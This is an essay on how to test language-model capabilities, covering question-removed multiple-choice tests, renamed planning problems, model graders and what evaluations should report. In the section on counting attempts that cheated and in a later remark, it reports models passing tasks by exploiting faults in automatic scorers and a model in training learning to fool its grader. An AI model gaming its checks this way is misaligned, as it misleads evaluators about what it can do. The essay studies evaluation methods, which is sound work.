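|---|---|---|---|
| What is 24 + 34? | 24 and 34 | 58 | Change |
| What is the sum of 23 and 34? | 23 and 34 | 57 | Stay the same |
| What is 24 + 33? | 24 and 33 | 57 | Stay the same |

The last row fits awkwardly with the test as Harding and Sharadin word it, because the query has changed but a model that adds correctly should give the same answer. A safer wording is that a change is relevant only if it alters the right answer. As before, I is the interpretation and f is addition. A change from input x to input x′ is irrelevant if I(x′) = I(x), and relevant if f(I(x′)) ≠ f(I(x)).

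The last row also distinguishes adding from multiplying, which the other two don't. A model that did either would change its answer when 23 became 24 and keep it when only the wording changed. In the last row, the sum stays at 57 but the product changes from 782 (23 × 34) to 792 (24 × 33), so only a model that multiplied would change its answer. Harding and Sharadin make the general point that to exclude a rival explanation, a tester has to find changes for which the two explanations predict different outputs.

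Comparing strings isn't enough to separate changes that alter the problem from those that only reword it. Replacing "23" with "24" alters one character but changes the sum, while the rewording in the second row alters most of the sentence without changing the sum. In a geography test, replacing "Niger" with "Nigeria" adds two letters and changes the country, but "Burma" and "Myanmar" are different words for the same country. The outputs need interpreting too, since "57" and "fifty-seven" are the same answer.

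So the test for whether a model is adding uses the interpretation under which adding is defined. This isn't circular, because the tester supplies the interpretation and the test doesn't assume the model has one. For a formal task such as copying, a tester can sort the changes just by comparing characters.

### The protocol and its limits

Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a procedure for evaluators:

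1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps under each.
3. Turn each query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Apply a test of whether each output is directed at X, chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Conclude that the model is able to X if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain. Otherwise conclude that it is not.

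Suppose a model answers 100 sums, the test classifies 90 of its outputs as attempts to add, and 81 of those are right. Its success rate is 81 out of 90, or 90%, whether the other ten answers were right or wrong. If the test had classified only five outputs as attempts and all five were right, the rate would be 100%, but on very little evidence. Harding and Sharadin warn against ascribing a capability to a model that tries the task on only a narrow range of queries.

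The protocol allows different prompts for different models, since a prompt that suits one may hinder another. An evaluator could abuse this by using a prompt that contains the answers. The fourth step is meant to catch this, since a model that repeats answers from its prompt isn't trying to work them out.

They admit that a behavioural test can't separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, such as understanding a text and being sensitive to which words occur together. They also admit that it works badly where almost any change to the input is relevant, as in translation, where a small rewording may call for a different answer. It can be hard to tell how much rewording is enough to rule out memorised answers. Behaviour never settles which explanation is best, and because little is known about how models work, testers can't make the assumptions they would make about a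 person, so they may have to examine and alter the model's internal states.

A harder problem arises when training stops a model from ever trying to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Most people would say this model has lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest fixing this by requiring that the model have a reasonable probability of taking some action that would lead to success.

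They also allow for narrower claims. If an auctioneer employs Kevin to inspect only vases that Kevin has memorised, Kevin can detect forgeries in that job, though not in general. When a claim is about a particular use, the tester should make only changes that the model could encounter in that use.

Researchers already test language models with changes that preserve a problem's meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a dispute over whether GPT-3 could work out what other people believe. In one study, it did about as well as nine-year-old children on classic stories about false beliefs. When another researcher made small changes to such stories that still required the same inference, language models did significantly worse. Millière and Buckner add that a test can be valid for people but not for a language model, because it relies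 on assumptions about how people solve it.

### Answering without the question

If researchers delete a multiple-choice question, leaving only the options, and a model still picks the right one, its choice can't have depended on the question.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag without the questions. The prompts included worked examples in the same form, from 5 for MMLU to 25 for ARC. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, by Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right. HellaSwag is the only one of the three datasets in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have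 revealed the right answers.

The researchers then tested possible explanations. If the models had memorised the tests, they should have named the right letter when shown the question with four blank options, or with the right answer printed four times. They rarely beat the baseline. The models could also have favoured certain options wherever they appeared, so the researchers showed them one option at a time. On ARC and MMLU, this gave lower scores than showing all the options together, which suggests that the models were comparing them. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, a model might choose the even one.

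The models may also have worked out the missing question from the options. When the researchers asked them to write a question that fit the options and then answer it, their accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to their accuracy with the options alone. The researchers examined 43 cases in which Llama had written an answerable question and chosen the right option. In 42% of them, Llama's question meant the same as the missing one. When Llama chose a wrong option, its question never matched the missing one.

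Newer models that reason before answering can also choose correct answers more often than chance without seeing the questions. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models, all of which scored well above chance this way. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved accuracy in most cases with the question, but in only 15 of 36 without it. The researchers read 180 reasoning traces on ARC items. Some relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the model recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. When the model guessed a question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% if it chose a wrong one. These findings depend on the traces being some guide to how the model reached its answer. The researchers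 ran several checks but treat the traces only as soft evidence.

One of their examples shows how a test's author can remove a cue. The question is what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the right answer.

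Training a model to pick the right option without seeing the question shows how much information about the answer the options contain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with the small model Qwen3-4B in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, and tested it on items it hadn't trained on.

| Test | Number of options | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
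|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |

MMLU-Pro has more wrong options than MMLU, which should make guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra ones, and this seems to have made the right answers easier to spot. The results don't show that ordinary models use these cues. Without the special training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and Chandak and colleagues note that a model may ignore such cues when it can see the question.

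### A filter that worked for one model

A test's author could delete every item that a model can answer without seeing the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options for each item, in eight random orders. It chose correctly 38.3% of the time, and it was right all eight times on 1,419 items, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. He removed the items it got right at least five times and a few without enough readable answers, which left 8,128.

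Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining items without the questions, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Most of the other models he tested at first were near chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which he added later, scored 49.3%. Filtering with a weaker model had left cues that stronger models could use.

A score above chance can also come from a fixed preference for one letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, but it answered A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29% of them. To estimate the score such a preference would produce, Ovcharov multiplied the rate at which a model chose each letter by the rate at which that letter was correct, then added the four products. This gives 28.7% for Llama, which accounts for nearly all of its score, and 25.0% for GPT-5.6, which leaves 26.5 points unexplained.

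He confirmed this on 400 of the remaining items by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. Let q_j be how often a model chooses position j, and a_j its accuracy when the right answer is there. If the model takes no notice of what the options say, then a_j = q_j, and so

a_A + a_B + a_C + a_D = q_A + q_B + q_C + q_D = 1

If a model's choices did not depend on where the correct answer was, its accuracies with that answer in each of the four positions would add up to 1, however strongly it preferred one position. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 2.009, an average of about 50% instead of 25%. Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred the last position, but its accuracies still added up to 1.427.

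GPT-5.6 may well have needed some knowledge of law to answer without seeing the questions. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". The two words look alike in Ukrainian, but the phrase in the Civil Code has "minor", so a model that knows the code can recognise it. That is evidence of legal knowledge, but not of an ability to decide which rule a question calls for. The problem didn't arise in LEXam, another collection of law exams, because its options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

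On the same 400 items, GPT-5.6 got 95.7% right with the questions and 52.4% without. Seeing the question therefore turned a wrong answer into a right one for at least 43% of the items, so the lower score doesn't show that the model ignores the questions when it has them. For the items it got right both times, the scores don't show whether it used the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that models are much more accurate on items they can also answer from the options alone. Such items could raise a score because they contain cues or because they are easy.

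### The same problem under other names

Planning tests have also shown that models depend on words that should make no difference. A planning problem describes a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and the solver has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The best-known example is Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. Researchers usually write such problems in a formal language that specifies what must be true before each action and what becomes true after it.

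Mystery Blocksworld renames the actions and the relations between blocks so that the names give no hint of their meaning. "Stack" might become "vtk". If r is the renaming, an action a leads from situation s to situation t in the original problem exactly when r(a) leads from r(s) to r(t) in the new one. A list of actions therefore solves the original problem exactly when the renamed list solves the renamed problem, and the shortest solutions to both have the same number of steps. Conventional planning programs do equally well on both versions because they do not use the meanings of names.

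Early language models solved very few renamed problems, and some solved none. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested much stronger models on 360 new problems of eight kinds. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. In the renamed versions, random strings replaced the names of actions, relations and objects. A program checked every plan. The last row of the table shows a conventional planner that won a section of a recent competition.

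| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 100% |

Every language model did worse overall with random names, though not on every kind of problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of the 45 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 39 with random ones, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems in total with random names, but it often wrote much longer reasoning for them.

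In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight kinds of disguised problem from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It might then have relied on solutions from its training data. But it never identified the other four kinds, and disguising them lowered its total on those only from 141 to 134, so recognising familiar puzzles can't explain most of its success on them.

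Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the relations in Blocksworld a few at a time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% when every relation had a new name. The model always attempted a plan, and the additional failures were plans with malformed actions or actions that the rules didn't permit at that point. Malformed actions are partly a formatting problem, so some of the drop may not reflect a failure to work out what to do.

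### Is it still planning?

These results could mean that the models can't plan, and have only learned what usually follows words such as "stack" and "unstack". They could also mean that the models can plan, but only when the problem is in familiar words. The conditional analysis helps to show that the two sides disagree about what renaming changes.

| Description of the capability | What renaming does | What GPT-5's fall from 205 to 152 shows |
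|---|---|---|
| Solve a problem with this structure, whatever the names | Changes only the wording | Some of its successes depended on the names |
| Solve a problem stated in familiar words | Poses a problem outside the task | Nothing about this capability |
| Solve a problem with this structure, posed in the way that suits the model best | Changes a background condition | The model does better with one way of posing problems |

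The first and last rows both identify a problem by its structure, but they use different parts of the conditional analysis. Under the behavioural test, a change in wording shouldn't affect the output. If a model solves a problem under one set of names and fails under another, that counts against saying that its success was directed at planning. But the definition requires only that the model succeed under *some* background conditions. If the names are part of the prompting strategy, ordinary names are better conditions, and the failures under random names don't matter. Harding and Sharadin's analysis doesn't determine whether to treat the names as wording or as part of the prompting strategy, so the evaluator has to decide before running the test.

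The first description fits the benchmark best. The program that checks the plans uses only the formal rules, so it would be odd to make the everyday meaning of "stack" part of the task. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) even redescribes Blocksworld without blocks, as a problem about a graph, a network of points joined by lines. But the structural description still needs some modest interpretation, because somebody has to translate the names back to see that a model has given the same plan under new names. The renaming is suitable for this translation because the tester fixes it in advance, it stays the same throughout, and applying it does none of the planning.

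On this description, "it can't plan" is wrong for the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many renamed problems as the conventional planner. GPT-5 solved 152 renamed problems, where ordinary names couldn't help it, so it does have some ability to plan, though a less reliable one than its first score suggests. GPT-4.1, however, solved only 20 of the 360 problems with ordinary names, which isn't reliable success under any of the three descriptions.

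A delivery company might reasonably prefer the second description, because its problems will always mention trucks and parcels, not renamed objects such as a "vtk". The higher score is the relevant one for this company, provided its terms are as familiar to the model as those in the test. A company with its own codes for depots and vehicles should pay more attention to the renamed results.

It is also uncertain how much of the fall is due to lost meaning. Random strings usually break into more tokens than common words, and they are harder to copy and tell apart. A useful control would use common words in the wrong places, such as "lemon" for "stack". If models did as badly with those, the likely cause would be the loss of familiar meanings. If they did much better, much of the difficulty would come from handling the random strings.

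### Counting attempts that cheated

A model sometimes passes a test by a method the task didn't allow, and the evaluator must decide how to count the pass. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published estimates of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate depends on how one counts the attempts in which the model cheated.

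Counting those attempts as failures can only lower a success rate, and counting them as successes can only raise it. Leaving them out gives a figure in between. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length:

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Succeeded honestly | 8 |
| Failed honestly | 6 |
| Passed by cheating | 6 |

The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we leave out the six cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond the horizon if cheating counts as failure and within it otherwise.

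Harding and Sharadin's protocol seems to support excluding the attempts in which the model cheated, since an attempt to get round a task is not aimed at doing it. But excluding them is fair only if the model cheats about as often on tasks it could have done as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the exclusion removes the tasks it finds hardest and makes it look more capable than it is. In the example, 40% would be the right figure if the model would have failed all six tasks without cheating. A tester could check this by closing the loophole and running those six tasks again. Closing the loophole would not change the task itself, so a model that had been doing the task should still pass.

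METR does not regard the June figures as robust. It had said in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three figures exceed that limit. Even the lowest figure depends on identifying the cheating correctly. The automatic scorer passes a model whether it did the work or exploited a fault in the scoring, much as some models passed SWE-bench tests that were nearly impossible to pass fairly. To tell the two apart, someone has to read the task's instructions and compare them with what the model did.

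## Graders that judge what an answer means

An evaluator can reduce both kinds of scoring error by having a person read the answers. Any English speaker can see that "fifty-seven" correctly answers "What is 23 + 34?", and a careful reader may also notice that a model cheated. But reading is slow. When Chandak and colleagues graded replies to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, each grader spent about five minutes per question. Evaluators therefore often have another language model read the answers.

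### One grading call

Chandak and colleagues published the prompt for their grader. For the addition example, a single call would contain these parts:

1. The question, "What is 23 + 34?"
2. The reference answer, "57".
3. The response, such as "They come to fifty-seven."
4. Instructions to decide only whether the response matches the reference. It must contain at least as much information, so "Labrador" matches "dog" but "dog" doesn't match "Labrador". Numbers may differ by less than 1%.
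5. The verdict. The grader writes some reasoning and then "1" or "0" between two tags, and a program copies the digit.

The grader's instructions partly determine which answers count as correct. A tolerance of 1% is sensible for physics, but with the same tolerance in an addition test, "197" would count as correct for the sum of 99 and 99.

Evaluators differ in whether they have the grader work through the problem. *OpenResearcher* (2026) prompts its grader to extract the final answer and compare it with the reference, without attempting the problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) requires the grader to reason through the problem before assessing the model's reasoning, from which a program has removed the final answer.

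If y is the response and r the reference, a grader that matches answers checks roughly whether I(y) = I(r). A grader without a reference has to check whether I(y) = f(I(x)), so it must work out the right answer itself. With a reference, a grader that can't add could still match "fifty-seven" with "57". For longer answers, grading without a reference can give a very different score. In one case from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader with supporting material found a serious flaw in a proof and gave it 1 point. Without that material, the grader gave it 7.

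### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching* as a replacement for multiple choice. The tested model is given the question without the options and writes its own answer, which a second model compares with the reference answer.

They measured how well different methods agree with a trusted set of verdicts, using a statistic called Scott's π:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

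P_o is the observed rate of agreement, and P_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side gives the verdict "correct". If 70% of a model's answers are right, a grader that marks every answer "correct" agrees with the true verdicts 70% of the time, but its π is about −0.18, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

The first test used hard problems from the MATH collection, with a rule-based program supplying the trusted verdicts.

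| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the answer to the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option as a continuation | 0.07 |

A very small model with the reference did much better than a very large one without it.

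No program can reliably mark free answers to MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses to each benchmark. They kept only questions that had a single right answer and that both considered specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged without a reference answer did worse. Over 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

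The human graders also compared responses with the reference answers, because few people could check such a range of questions any other way. Their agreement with the matchers is therefore evidence that the matchers compare answers well, but not that the reference answers are true. The filtering also removed many questions in law, psychology and history, where a single right answer is less common.

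Answer matching changed how 17 models ranked. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably, while some of OpenAI's smaller models rose. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy dropped by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60%. Using a different matcher did not significantly change the rankings. These differences are therefore more likely due to the change of task, since producing an answer is harder than choosing one. An evaluator who wants to know how well models choose among options should still use multiple choice.

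### Answers that are mathematical objects

Equations, sets and matrices are especially hard for rule-based programs to grade because people can write the same object in many ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule-based program that failed to match "−4ni" with "−4in".

The researchers collected 200 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Math-verify had accepted half, and o3 had accepted the other half. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which the labels matched. O3 was right on 94% of these and math-verify on 6%.

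The two figures have to add up to 100% because the graders disagreed about every answer. So the 6% doesn't measure math-verify's general accuracy, which was far higher in the study by Huang and colleagues. The set also leaves out answers that both graders got wrong. On the same 168 answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched the human labels 95% of the time, Qwen3-4B 92%, and General-verifier, a small model trained specifically for this job, 83%.

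The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards from three of these graders. The problems came from two collections: DeepScaleR, where most answers are short, and their own Principia Collection, where every answer is a mathematical object. The table shows average scores over several benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 13.3.

| Grader that gave the rewards | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
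|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of grader made a large difference only when the answers were hard to check. General-verifier agreed with people on most of the disputed answers, yet training with it on the Principia Collection left the model worse than before. This may be because general-verifier accepted too many wrong answers. It had the lowest precision of the model graders, and training tends to steer a model toward the wrong answers its grader accepts.

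The gain also appears on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are plain numbers. After training on the Principia Collection, the model scored 22.7% there with GPT-OSS-120B's rewards and 5.5% with math-verify's. This suggests that the gain on the benchmarks' mathematical objects, which o3 graded, was not just due to a bias in o3 towards the kind of answers another model had rewarded.

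### Where reading goes wrong

A grader that relies on reference answers will repeat their mistakes. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied five systems' answers to general-knowledge questions. After two people fact-checked a sample, the researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in the dataset were factually correct. These had often been rejected because the list of accepted answers was incomplete or out of date. They estimated that about 4% of the answers marked right were wrong.

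Their own grader, FactForm, accepts any answer that matches the reference, unless it contains a material error. If an answer doesn't match, the grader consults a short note based on Wikipedia, which a separate model call writes without seeing the answer. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, this grader could accept "Kraków" once someone updated Wikipedia. In the table, *lenient error* is the average score given to wrong answers, and *strict error* is the average shortfall from full marks on correct ones.

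| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| BEM, a model trained to compare answers | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| Language model with the reference, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

FactForm has the lowest strict error, but it accepts more wrong answers than the ordinary yes-or-no grader.

A correct reference answer may not make clear how much detail a response needs. Under Chandak and colleagues' rule, "dog" is not enough when the reference is "Labrador". The rules in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) allow a response to be broader or narrower than the reference, so "dog" might pass. They also let the grader's own knowledge occasionally override the reference.

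Graders can also credit a response with a final answer it never gave. Experts who checked 100 verdicts for *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) found few mistakes on responses that a length limit had cut short. In most of those mistakes, the response had mentioned the right answer only as a possibility before it was cut off, and the grader treated it as the response's choice.

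In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), the grader received the same document as the system it was checking and could correct that system's output. The corrected values matched the true ones 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the system's original values. Correcting the output is useful in a product, but a test that scored the corrected values would break the rule that a decoder must not do the model's work.

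Proofs often leave many gaps for a grader to fill. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three language-model judges with human experts, and the judges agreed with the experts about whether a whole proof was valid in 71% to 84% of cases. Agreement was 95% when a model translated each step into formal logic and a theorem prover checked it. The prover accepts a step only if it follows from the premises it receives, but the translating model could still add a premise that the proof doesn't state.

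Some errors come from the standard a grader applies. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick, as a grader, passed 90.2% of a set of university-level proofs, whereas experts passed 67.7%. In some examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a grader identified the student's main mistake but still gave too many marks. Some graders also accept answers that have no content.

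Human graders disagree as well. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners for the Thai bar gave the same essay 1, 7 and 8. The candidate had reached the right conclusions but hadn't cited the section of law that contained a crucial exception. One examiner treated this omission as decisive. Three language models gave marks in between. No grader could have agreed with all three examiners, because the marking rules didn't settle how much the omission mattered.

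The instructions given to a grading model can change its marks just as much. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) compared models with two people who had each marked the computer-vision exams of 570 students. The best model had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the two people differed by 2.61. But when given a short instruction to be strict, 14 of 17 openly available models had average errors of at least 8 marks or stopped grading. On a second exam, the same instruction made ten models worse and improved seven that had been too generous.

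A single grader can also contradict itself. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a grader sometimes judged a first answer equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, but not the first to the third. No interpretation of the answers fits all three verdicts, so they had to adjust the verdicts before they could group the answers by meaning.

### Who interprets the verdict?

A sceptic can object that a model grader doesn't bring meaning into the score. Its verdict is a token such as "1", and a program only checks which token it is. If the tested model's answer, say "57", needs an interpretation, so does the grader's "1". Adding more graders to judge the first wouldn't solve this, because their verdicts would also be tokens.

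The evaluator decides in advance that "1" means "correct" for every question, so its meaning is easy to state. Knowing whether the grader gives a "1" to all and only the responses with the right meaning is harder. People can check this by reading a sample of the same responses and comparing their verdicts with the grader's, whereas adding more graders doesn't settle it.

This calibration ends the regress in practice because the claim was about what the answers mean to people who share a language, and those people are now reading the answers. The grader's scores only have to vary with what the evaluator wants to measure, as a thermometer's readings vary with a fever, so the grader doesn't have to understand anything.

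Calibrating a grader on a small sample can miss rare errors. If the grader makes no mistakes on 50 random responses, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is still nearly 6%. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), one person checked 50 responses from each model for each type of question and agreed with the grader at least 98% of the time. This is good evidence for the grader, but it doesn't measure how much two people would have disagreed with each other.

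The sample also provides little evidence about how the grader would judge different responses. Chandak and colleagues didn't test responses written to fool their matchers, and in the study by Huang and colleagues, a model in training learned to fool the grader. People and graders can make the same mistake if both rely on a faulty reference answer. Agreement between them also doesn't show that the grader understands the answers, or explain what makes the people's reading correct. An evaluator can have enough evidence to use the score while those philosophical questions remain open.

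### What an evaluation should report

Readers can check a capability claim only if they know what the evaluator was testing. The task description should specify the range of queries, the background conditions, and whether the output format is part of the task.

The evaluator should also publish the interpretation, including the wordings, tolerances and levels of detail that count as the same answer. *SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark about finding patterns in tables, does this well. A program checks clear numerical answers to within 5%, a language model grades most of the rest, and empty answers fail automatically. A correct answer with an added explanation still passes unless the explanation contradicts or obscures the answer. Human graders need similar rules. The rules in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) specify which missing steps make a proof incorrect, and the researchers refined them with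 the graders.

The scorer's errors should appear in both directions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a grader's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human ones:

| | People said correct | People said incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader said correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader said incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The overall agreement of 88.3% hides the fact that nearly all the errors were too strict. The grader accepted 85% of the correct answers (r) and about 3% of the incorrect ones (e). If it passes a share s of the answers in a larger test, the model's true accuracy is roughly

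a = (s − e) / (r − e)

A reported score of 70% would then correspond to an accuracy of about 82%. This correction assumes the error rates stay the same, but they may differ for another model or set of questions.

Errors in one direction can reverse a comparison. Feng and colleagues used exact-match verdicts to choose among methods for estimating how likely an answer was to be right. On 141 answers, the chosen methods looked better than the models' own stated confidence under exact match but worse under human verdicts. In a second sample, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

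Finally, the evaluator should publish a random sample of outputs with the scorer's verdicts, and say who read them and how often the readers disagreed with the scorer. The sample should include both failures and passes, because a reader might find a correct answer that was rejected for being written as "fifty-seven", or a "57" that passed even though the model copied it from its instructions.
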